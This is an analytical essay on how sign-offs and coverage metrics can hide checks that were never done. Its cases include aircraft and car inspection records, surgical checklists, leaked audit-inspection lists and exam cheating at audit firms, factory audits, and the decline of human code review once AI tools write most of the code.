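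A separate 787 case shows why a missing record can be safer than a false one. In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of fuel tank sealant on certain 787s. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, explains that Boeing had no documents confirming the required production inspections. The FAA's earlier proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), went further, stating that some sealant never received them. In either case the FAA had a reason to inspect the tanks, which it estimated would take 34 hours per aircraft on 60 US-registered aircraft. If someone had falsely filled in the missing entries, the records would have looked complete and probably nobody would have reopened the tanks. A coverage metric wrongly counts the gap as a failure and the false entry as a success.

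Staff at Nissan did inspect the cars, but falsely recorded who had done it. Japanese rules required certified inspectors to do the final check on cars for the domestic market. When transport ministry officials visited Nissan's plants in September 2017, they found uncertified staff doing the job. Nissan's report to the ministry that November described how these staff had stamped the paperwork with certified inspectors' personal seals. It said the practice may have dated back to 1979 at one plant. Nissan blamed a shortage of certified inspectors and managers who did not know enough about what happened on the factory floor.

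Nissan recalled about 1.2 million cars for reinspection. In October it also had to suspend production for the Japanese market, because some plants had continued the practice after the company announced that it had stopped. Workers who had seen the seals change hands for years may have regarded certification as a formality. The quality of inspections may not have suffered, since an experienced but uncertified worker could catch as many faults as a certified one. But nobody could use the seals to check this, because they no longer identified who had inspected each car.

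### Surgical safety checklists

Surgical checklists offer the best evidence on what happens when a useful check becomes a reporting requirement, because researchers have measured patients' outcomes and watched what teams do. The World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist in 2008. The surgical team is supposed to pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. During these pauses, members confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that antibiotics have been given, introduce themselves and count the instruments, among other things. Someone then records that the team completed the checklist.

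*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third. Observers also tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time. Teams carried out all six in 34 per cent of operations before the change and 57 per cent afterwards, so even under study conditions many patients did not receive all six.

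Ontario made hospitals publicly report their use of surgical checklists from July 2010, and they reported using one in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
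| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Source of outcome data | Staff who followed patients in hospital | Administrative health records |

One explanation is that Ontario's teams recorded the checklist as complete without properly using it. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued this in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), a commentary published with the study. He pointed out that ticking boxes prevents complications only if the team performs the actions behind them. Urbach and colleagues had the hospitals' own reports of compliance but did not watch operations, so their data cannot confirm or refute his explanation.

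Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas and found the kind of gap that Leape had in mind. The hospital's records showed 100 per cent compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist, but the observers did not see any team complete all 13 items, and teams performed 4 on average. Nearly all teams confirmed the patient's name and the procedure, so patients would have had some protection against the wrong operation, but much less against the problems that the other items address.

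In *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres* (2013), Pickering and colleagues watched 294 operations at five English hospitals. Teams attempted the pause before the incision in 87 per cent of operations, but the final pause in only 9 per cent. When they paused before the incision, they communicated all the required information 55 per cent of the time, and some of the team were absent in almost a quarter of cases. The final pause comes when the surgeon may already be leaving and the next patient is waiting, which could explain why so few teams attempted it.

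Leape's explanation can account for the whole difference only if the checklist was used properly in fewer than 28 per cent of operations. This assumes that proper use cuts complications by 36 per cent, as the eight-hospital results suggest, and that ticking the boxes without doing the checks achieves nothing. Ontario's estimate for complications is compatible with a reduction of at most about 10 per cent, and 10 divided by 36 is 28 per cent. That is very low for hospitals reporting almost universal use, though the Texas observations make it conceivable.

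The two studies' results could also differ for reasons other than box-ticking. The eight-hospital study may have overstated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and staff knew that researchers were watching them. Ontario's hospitals may also have already been doing most of what is on the checklist. In the earlier study's high-income hospitals, the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been due to chance, although complications clearly fell.

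Three months may also be too short for a surgical team to change how its members talk to one another, and administrative records miss some complications that staff at the bedside would notice. The study's margin of error runs from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of dying to a 3 per cent increase, so its results are consistent with a worthwhile reduction in deaths as well as with no effect.

Better-controlled evidence suggests that the checklist can work. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent when two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist in random order across five surgical specialties. However, two hospitals in a trial may have made more effort than 101 hospitals under a reporting rule.

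Comparing deaths among patients with complete and incomplete checklists can mislead, because a team rushing to save a patient in an emergency may leave the form unfinished, and that patient is more likely to die anyway. *Effects of the introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on in-hospital mortality* (van Klei et al., 2012) reports such a comparison from a Dutch university hospital. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those with fully completed checklists had less than half the odds of dying, while those with partial or missing ones had no clear benefit. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but this cannot account for everything that makes an emergency dangerous.

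Ontario's result is probably due partly to box-ticking and partly to the checklist having a smaller true benefit than the first study suggested. The province could have learned much more by sending observers to a sample of operations. If they had found teams using the checklist properly and outcomes had still not improved, the checklist itself would have been in doubt. Reported compliance was close to its maximum, and nobody could tell from it whether the checklist was weak or teams hardly used it.

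### Approving the output of AI systems

PxDx relied on a list of matching codes, which is much simpler than current AI systems. These systems produce fluent text that people may approve because it looks finished. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets can turn such approval into "procedural theater". He reports that in his own research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. His essay discusses experiments and policy but does not document a workplace where this happened.

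Courts have documented individual failures in detail. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from *Johnson v. Dunn* over false citations in two filings. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT to find the citations and had not verified them. A lawyer's signature on a federal court filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, but nobody whose name was on these filings had checked the citations. The opposing lawyers discovered they were false when they tried to look them up.

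This was a failure to check a handful of citations, so it is weak evidence about bulk approval. PxDx and Australia's Robodebt notices are still more informative about that, even though both used simpler technology. Legal citations are also unusually easy to check, and the opposing side has a strong reason to check them. When an official approves hundreds of AI-written letters a day, there may be no opponent with a reason to check them.

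### Shared features and differences

In each case, people still carried out part of the process, which helped the record look credible. The cases differ in how much they carried out and in whether the organisation had accepted the shortcut.

| Case | What still took place | Did the organisation accept it? | Who exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GMAC | A comparison of the amounts owed | Yes, according to the signer | A homeowner's lawyer |
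| Cigna | An automated match of codes | Yes, according to former executives | Former staff and reporters |
| Boeing 787 | No test, only a record of one | No | A co-worker |
| Nissan | An inspection by uncertified staff | Against the rules, but routine in its plants | Ministry officials |
| Surgical checklists | Some of the items | Varied between hospitals | Observers in the theatre |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Lawyers prepared and filed the documents | No evidence that it did | Opposing lawyers |

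In all of these cases, signing took much less effort than examining, and the people who received the signature had no routine way to tell whether the examination had happened. The people who exposed the problem could see more than the record. They were often outside the organisation, though Boeing's case shows that a colleague can do it when managers are willing to listen. Where volumes were very high, as at GMAC and Cigna, comparing the workload with the available hours would have revealed the problem much earlier. This comparison would not have helped at Boeing, where a few people skipped one test, or at Nissan, where somebody did spend time on each car.

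These cases all came to light, so they cannot show how often people sign without checking. They probably overrepresent cases where an opponent, a patient or a regulator had a reason to investigate. They also show little about how many defects got through, since an unchecked affidavit can be accurate and an untested join can be sound.

The right response depends on whether the organisation had accepted the shortcut. Boeing could discipline the workers who broke its rules, and it thanked the worker who spoke up. Replacing Stephan at GMAC would have achieved little, because the next signer would have faced the same 400 documents a day.

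## Recognising audits prepared for the inspector

An auditor's report on a company's accounts is also a sign-off, but regulators later examine some of the work behind it. The prospect of an inspection makes signing without checking riskier. It also gives audit firms a reason to improve their inspection results, and some have done so by preparing for the inspector instead of auditing better.

### How regulators check an audit

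Auditors' working papers record their tests, evidence and conclusions. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest firms every year. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, interview staff and review the firm's quality controls, including training and exams. In the PCAOB's *Inspection of Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu Auditores Independentes* (2016), the more serious deficiencies are those where the firm appeared to have signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still be correct.

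A firm's deficiency rate is the share of its inspected audits that have deficiencies. It is more informative about the work than a count of signatures, but it doesn't estimate the quality of all the firm's audits, because the PCAOB typically uses confidential analyses to choose which audits to inspect, rather than choosing at random. The samples are also small. In the 2013 inspections of KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, 23 of 50 audits (46 per cent) had deficiencies, up from 34 per cent a year earlier. Even if the 50 audits had been chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so chance could account for the rise.

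The PCAOB keeps secret which audits it will inspect until shortly before an inspection. According to *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*, a 2019 press release from federal prosecutors in New York, the secrecy is meant to stop auditors from doing extra work on the chosen audits or changing their papers for them.

### KPMG and the confidential inspection lists

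For three years in a row, KPMG obtained the PCAOB's selections of audits to inspect. The firm admitted the facts set out in the order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. SEC staff had strongly criticised the firm's inspection results, and KPMG had made improving them a priority.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. He brought a list of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and the criteria it had used to select them. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, told him to remember where his "paycheck came from". The list arrived too late for KPMG to change much, because it had already locked nearly all the working papers. But partners who knew why the PCAOB had chosen their audits could prepare better answers to its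 questions.

KPMG had also hired a consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would inspect in 2016, and Sweet gave the consultant the PCAOB's confidential criteria. A firm could try to predict inspections from public information without breaking any rule, but it would still be gaming if it then improved only the audits it expected inspectors to see.

In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had just missed a promotion, called Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who now worked at KPMG. He read her the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its reports on all 13, but professional standards gave it 45 days after each report to assemble the final file. Auditors may do administrative work during that period, but they must finish the audit before issuing the report.

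Seven of the 13 clients were banks in a programme KPMG had set up to improve its audits of loan-loss allowances, the sums banks set aside for loans borrowers may not repay. Staff from the national office reviewed those seven files again and suggested changes, and the audit teams decided which to adopt. To hide the purpose of this second review, one partner told the teams for all 35 banks in the programme that the office was gathering information to finish its ordinary work.

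That year the inspectors made no comments on KPMG's auditing of general loan-loss allowances, which they had often criticised before. Of the bank audits that Sweet had reviewed, they singled out two as successes worth learning from. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the auditing of allowances in six.

The replacement inspections give the best indication of how much the list helped KPMG, but they are a rough guide because there were only ten and inspectors who knew about the leak may have looked harder. KPMG's improvement programme could also have improved some of the original audits before anyone saw the list. Thomas Whittle, the partner who oversaw inspections, evidently thought the list mattered, because he worried that without one for the following year, deficiencies would return and be difficult to explain.

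In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 audits. Middendorf called the information "too good not to use". The audits were still in progress, so KPMG could have improved the auditing itself and not just the files. That might have benefited investors in the 47 companies, but the inspections would then have been a poor guide to the firm's other audits. One partner became suspicious when Sweet warned her of an inspection. Her concerns reached the firm's management, who reported the matter to the PCAOB before anyone changed the relevant papers.

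KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for using the lists and for cheating on staff exams. It also began locking its files within two business days of issuing a report. This leaves much less time to rework them, but it would not have protected the 2017 inspections, because the leak came while the audits were under way.

The criminal cases ultimately failed. In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both remained free while they appealed. In 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that an agency's confidential information about planned regulations was not "property" under the wire fraud law. Prosecutors conceded in a July 2023 motion that this reasoning also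 covered the inspection lists.

King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) recounts that the court sent the cases back for dismissal that December. According to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024), Holder, Sweet, Whittle and another former partner, David Britt, had pleaded guilty, and their convictions were thrown out too. Holder had already served eight months. The dismissals depended on the meaning of "property", not on any doubt that the leaks had happened. Compliance Week reports that in 2021 the SEC barred Britt and Whittle indefinitely from practising before it as accountants. An organisation that relies on secret samples should have its own penalties for leaks, since the criminal law may not provide any.

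### Working papers altered before an inspection

Even without a leak, auditors can change a file after the inspection notice arrives. The Financial Reporting Council, which inspects audits in the United Kingdom, describes two cases at KPMG's British firm in *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022). A tribunal concluded that staff had written meeting minutes for the inspectors of the Carillion audit and presented them as made at the time of the meetings. In the Regenersis case, a working paper falsely stated that the auditors had performed certain work. KPMG reported the misconduct itself and paid a fine of £14.4 million.

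The complaint in this case was only about misleading the inspectors, and it did not allege that either audit was badly done or that the companies' accounts were wrong. The FRC investigated the quality of the Carillion audits separately, and in October 2023 it fined KPMG £21 million for serious failures, including some in the 2016 audit that the inspectors had examined. An altered file shows that somebody misled the inspectors, but someone must examine the work separately to establish whether the audit was poor. The tribunal also distinguished between the people involved, finding that one employee who created false minutes on instruction, without questioning it, had lacked integrity but had not been dishonest.

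The PCAOB (2016) found that a partner at Deloitte's Brazilian firm had told junior staff to alter papers from a 2010 audit before a 2012 inspection, to hide known deficiencies in the work. Several partners then gave false testimony under oath, and the firm paid an $8 million penalty.

Small firms have done the same with simpler methods. Staff at Raines & Fischer changed their computers' clocks and printed documents to PDF to hide late alterations, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions firm for deceiving inspection staff*. Another auditor, Heber Maughan, wrote papers months after the original audits and added sign-off dates suggesting he had prepared them at the time. The PCAOB (2025) found that he gave inspectors or investigators altered papers from eight audits. It barred him permanently and fined him $10,000, but would have fined him $75,000 if he could have paid more.

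The timing of edits can reveal that a file was changed for an inspection. CPA Practice Advisor's *Three Accounting Firms Got in Trouble for Breaking PCAOB Rules* describes an audit by Goldman & Co. whose file should have been complete by 14 May 2023. The PCAOB announced its inspection on 31 May, and between 6 and 22 June staff changed 28 working papers and added four. The charge was late documentation, not deception, but a regulator that saw only the finished file might have thought it had been completed on time. A firm's own edit history helps only if the people who edit the file cannot also change the history or the clock that timestamps it.

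### Cheating on the exams

Audit firms train their staff in accounting rules and ethics, then test them. At KPMG in the United States, anyone who failed an exam three times had to repeat the course and stop audit work until they passed, and staff understood that a failure could reduce their pay. The SEC found that auditors at all levels, including partners who led audits, had shared answers. Some shared answers to tests on training that the SEC had ordered in 2017, after KPMG failed to audit an oil and gas company properly. Nobody reported the sharing to the firm's ethics hotline before the firm started to investigate.

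Other auditors lowered the pass mark. The web link to each exam contained the required score, such as "MasteryScore=70", and the server accepted whatever number the user typed in its place. Twenty-eight auditors did this four or more times, and some people passed with less than 25 per cent of their answers correct. If each question had four options, they could have done about as well by guessing. People who copied answers may have known the material and wanted to save time, but the firm could not tell them apart from people who had learned nothing.

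The problem occurred at more than one firm and in more than one country. In April 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG Netherlands $25 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed, for widespread answer sharing over five years and for misrepresenting what the firm knew about it (PCAOB, 2024). It also permanently barred the firm's former head of assurance. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *PCAOB Auditor Cheating Reflects Inappropriate Tone at the Top* quotes the board's chair, Erica Williams, as saying that the chief executive had learned that the firm's statements were inaccurate, but the firm corrected them only after a second whistleblower came forward.

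In June 2025 the PCAOB (2025) fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million. Hundreds of people at each firm had been involved between 2018 and 2022. The tests covered subjects such as professional integrity, according to CFO Dive. The three firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. The PCAOB said it would have fined them significantly more if they had not cooperated, which probably explains some of the gap between their penalties and KPMG's.

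All four of the largest networks were involved in one country, so a single firm's bad culture is not a sufficient explanation. All four required staff to pass tests that colleagues could answer for them, and passing mattered to the firms whether or not staff had learned anything from the course.

Staff can now get test answers from an AI tool instead of a colleague. Press reports in February 2026 said that KPMG Australia had fined a partner A$10,000 for using an AI tool to answer questions in an internal course about AI. Investigators in the earlier American case could search staff emails and text messages for shared answers, but someone who uses a chatbot on a private device leaves no such messages.

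The number of sanctions is a poor guide to how common these practices are. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, while penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. The board changed leadership that year, so the decline may reflect its priorities rather than auditors' behaviour.

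### The dispute over audit quality indicators

Inspections cover few audits, and the results can be slow to appear. The PCAOB's report on its 2013 inspections of KPMG came out in September 2014. Investor advocates have therefore long asked for regular figures, often called audit quality indicators, on audit firms and individual audits. In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule requiring firms to report such metrics, including audit staff's workload, their training hours and the share of the work done by partners and managers.

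The rule needed the SEC's approval and never took effect. The PCAOB withdrew it on 11 February 2025 (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting*, 2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025), much of the accounting industry had opposed it, and the PCAOB wanted to ensure that the SEC, which had changed greatly under the Trump administration, would support a final version. The project remained on the board's agenda at the time.

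According to Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*, supporters of the proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics argued that shareholders, who vote on whether to ratify a company's auditor, need more consistent and useful information. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, warned of unintended consequences, and its main example was that the rules could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing public companies (WICPA, *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics*, 2025). This concern is plausible, but it does not show whether the figures would have been informative.

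Training hours would have been easy to game. The exam scandals show that a firm can record completed courses for people who skipped the learning, and a published figure would have given firms another reason to do so. Partners' hours, if accurate, are more useful, but partners largely record their own time, and an hour on an audit could be spent on a hard judgement or in a routine meeting.

There is a stronger case for publishing workload figures because, like the daily volume at GMAC, they can show that proper checking was impossible. A partner responsible for more audits than the available hours allow cannot have checked them all properly, whatever the files contain. A normal workload would prove little, and firms could make theirs look normal by discouraging staff from recording overtime. So the metrics might have worked better for choosing which audits to inspect than for ranking firms.

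Readers may rank firms even when nobody intends them to. The FRC sorted audit firms into three tiers by their impact on the British market, not by quality. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality* (2025) acknowledged that people had come to see the tiers as a "league table" and said the FRC would stop reporting on firms this way.

### Counting the use of AI tools

For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, asked the country's six largest audit firms how they approve and monitor automated tools for assessing risks and gathering evidence. Some of these tools use machine learning, for example to identify unusual transactions in a company's full records. None of the firms formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many audit teams used the more common tools, typically to manage licences, and one firm reported usage against targets.

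All six firms tested whether tools worked as intended before releasing them, and some reviewed them again later, but they lacked evidence that audits improved once teams started using the tools. Scottish Financial News overstated this finding when it reported in a headline that major firms used AI "without quality oversight". The firms answered in 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and other office help, so their practices may have changed since.

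A usage target has much the same weakness as a coverage target. A team can run the tool and ignore what it flags, or use it on simple accounts where it adds little. Comparing the deficiency rates of audits with and without the tool would be better, but could still mislead if stronger teams adopt new tools first. Firms already test some tools on a few audits before wider release. They could learn whether a tool helps by choosing those audits at random and having independent reviewers compare them with similar audits done without it.

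### Factory audits and who carries them out

Clothing brands and other buyers commission social audits to check working conditions in the factories that supply them. Usually no public inspector comparable to the PCAOB reviews these audits, so a bad audit may be discovered only after an accident. In August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a private labour standard that includes health and safety. On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits.

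A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but that does not explain why the workers could not get out. The certificate cannot show whether the auditors overlooked the exits or managers had opened them for the visit. Either way, a buyer who relied on the certificate had no warning that workers could be trapped.

Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

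A factory can lower its violation count by making conditions safer, but also by getting a less experienced audit team or paying for its own audit. A buyer who uses the count as a metric can at least record who audited each factory and who paid, and avoid comparing counts from very different teams. The auditors were not assigned at random, so some of the differences in counts could come from the factories. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, is stronger evidence that payment arrangements affect what auditors report.

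## Reading review-coverage figures when AI writes the code

A software team can have a second person review every change. Its review coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed, has become harder to interpret now that AI tools write much of the code and also review some of it.

### Why coverage came to stand for quality

A pull request shows the reviewer which lines the author wants to add or delete, usually with a short description of the purpose. The reviewer can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve the request. If the author revises the code, the reviewer may look again. Review catches defects and spreads knowledge of the program through the team.

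Research on projects where people wrote the code gave some support for using review coverage as a measure of software quality. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh and colleagues, 2014) studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and found that both coverage and participation (how actively reviewers took part) were related to post-release defects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar link for reviewers' expertise.

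These are associations, and the neglected parts of a program may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being old or unpopular to work on. The participation result is another reason not to rely on coverage alone. The associations may also be weaker when an AI tool writes the changes and the reviewer has twice as many to review.

### A company that asked for twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

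The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent, overtaking human review within months of the announcement. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent, while the share with a silent approval stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before.

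People nevertheless reviewed more pull requests than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to those two periods, the number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The company could therefore have truthfully reported either that its staff were reviewing more than twice as many changes or that nine times as many were going through without human review.

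Its speed figures could be misread in a similar way. The time within which nine in ten merged pull requests were finished rose to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a commented human review, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. The overall figure improved because more pull requests skipped that review.

### One company, several coverage figures

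The company's coverage depends heavily on what counts as a review:

| What counts as a review | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review, by a person or an AI tool | At least 89% | At least 84% |
| A review by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| A review by a person, including silent approvals | 89% | 68% |
| A review by a person with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

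The figures for "any review" are minimums because it is unclear how many pull requests had both a human and an AI review. Coverage by that definition could have stayed the same or risen to 100 per cent, but it fell by nearly half if only human reviews with comments count. By April 2026, 84 per cent of pull requests had an AI review and 68 per cent had a human one, so at least 16 per cent had only an AI review.

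Whether to count AI reviews depends on the purpose of the figure. A manager who wants fewer defects to escape review might reasonably count them if the tool has a good detection rate, though He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools. A regulator who asked for human oversight should not count them, however many defects they catch.

A coverage target is also easy to game by changing what counts as a review. If this company had had a target, it could have counted all reviews instead of only human ones, much as English hospitals reclassified trolleys as beds. That would have hidden the fall in human review without falsifying any records. Counting only reviews with comments would make the target harder to meet by accident but no harder to game, because a reviewer can type "looks good" in a second.

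### Whether the target weakened review

This company is a better example of the multitask model than of people gaming a coverage target. Managers set a target for output, which they could count, and people did less review, which had no target. Human coverage visibly fell as a result. But AI would have made code easier to write even without a target, and there is no comparison company that adopted the tools without one.

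The timing suggests that using the tools mattered more than the target. Output barely changed when the target was announced. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and kept growing as they used it more. The target probably still contributed indirectly, because many developers started using AI after the announcement.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had inflated the output count. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk pull requests, but the median grew from 35 to 61 lines. Padding the count with routine work would have caused a surge in maintenance, but new features and bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. These checks make crude gaming unlikely, but the researchers acknowledge that they do not establish how much the added code was worth. AI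 tools may simply write longer code.

The thinner review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Authors who merged an AI-labelled pull request were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository in the following week than after merging another pull request. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with bug fixes.

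This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it could miss slower damage. Someone has to notice a defect before reverting it, and people who read less of the code may notice fewer defects. Also, when volume triples, the number of reverts can rise a lot while their share falls.

He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, pull requests with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew about 9 per cent more human comments. The fall in coverage therefore seems to reflect a change in the whole review process, rather than reviewers waving AI-written code through. Part of the change was deliberate, since late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

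Such a policy can be sensible if it frees people to check riskier changes. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and setting targets for review coverage and depth as well as for output. At this company, the median reviewer commented on no more pull requests than before, so little suggests that reviewers used the time they saved to look more closely.

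### What a silent approval can mean

A reviewer who reads a correct change carefully may have no comments. Approvals without comments were also common before anyone used AI to write most of their code. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7 per cent had reviews with no comments. "LGTM" stands for "looks good to me", and the "smell" is a superficial review.

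When the researchers examined reviews by hand, they found that reviews without comments were 3.5 times as likely to be superficial as those with comments. This supports treating a lack of comments as a warning sign, but the ratio alone is not enough to work out how many reviews without comments were superficial. If 10 per cent of reviews with comments were superficial, for example, the figure for those without would be 35 per cent, and most reviewers who left no comments would still have done their job.

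Pull requests with comment-free reviews also tended to have more late commits, which are changes the author adds after the reviewer has approved. Unless someone looks again, these changes enter the program under an approval given for an earlier version, and a coverage figure still counts the whole pull request as reviewed. Unlike inattention, these unreviewed changes are easy to measure, because the platform records the time of each approval and commit.

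The study found no significant difference in how often people reopened the issues that the pull requests were meant to resolve. Perhaps comments make little difference to whether a fix works, or perhaps reviewers tend to stay silent on simple changes that were unlikely to fail. Reopened issues are also a crude measure, since they miss any defect that nobody connects with the original issue.

Simple changes are a less convincing explanation for the silent approvals at the company studied by He and colleagues. These approvals held steady at about half of all pull requests while the typical pull request became three quarters longer. Some of the extra lines may have been routine and quick to check, but on average reviewers had more to read before approving without comment.

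### Stable coverage and fewer comments in open-source projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The analysis is background to their proposal, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, for auditing whether staff understand AI-written work. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had submitted a formal review within eight weeks, so approvals without comments counted.

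For pull requests with no detected AI involvement, coverage rose only slightly, from about 77 or 78 per cent in early 2024 to 79 per cent in June 2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by more than half, from 3.96 to 1.82. A manager who watched only coverage would have missed this drop, which Bodkin and colleagues see as a possible sign of reduced attention.

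The fall looks less dramatic after allowing for the size of the changes. The number of lines and comments per pull request can be worked out from the published counts:

| Reviewed pull requests | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per pull request | Comments per pull request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No detected AI, early 2024 | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
| No detected AI, June 2026 | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
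| Detected AI, June 2026 | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |

Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request, and the average pull request was about 65 per cent longer. The extra length accounts for more than half of the fall in comments per line. Length also accounts for the whole difference in comments per line between AI and non-AI pull requests in June 2026, because reviewers wrote about as many comments on an AI pull request as on a non-AI one.

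It is debatable whether longer changes should receive proportionally more comments. A longer change can contain more defects, so the same number of comments could mean a less thorough check. But Bodkin and colleagues counted every file, including automatically generated ones, and nobody needs to comment on thousands of generated lines. Reviewers may also leave small matters such as style to AI reviewers. The drop of a quarter in comments per pull request is therefore better evidence of declining attention than the drop of half in comments per line, though either drop could have another cause.

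The mix of repositories also affects the figures. In June 2026, reviewers covered 71 per cent of pull requests with detected AI and 79 per cent of the others. These figures give the most weight to the repositories with the most pull requests. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted repositories by their number of regular contributors, both figures were 78 per cent. The gap seems to come from busy repositories that review relatively little, so it is poor evidence that reviewers neglect code because AI wrote it.

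Automated bulk submission makes a larger difference. Bodkin and colleagues separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, without trying to establish whether AI had written the pull requests. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but only 20 per cent in June 2026. Among repositories active throughout, the June figure was 44 per cent, so much of the decline came from changes in the set of repositories.

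These accounts also submitted a growing share of all merged pull requests. Overall coverage, including their pull requests and those with detected AI, fell from about 76 per cent to about 68 per cent, while coverage of the remaining pull requests held steady. An organisation can therefore keep its reported coverage stable by leaving automated submissions out of the calculation. It may have a good reason to do so, but readers need to know how much of the work the figure excludes.

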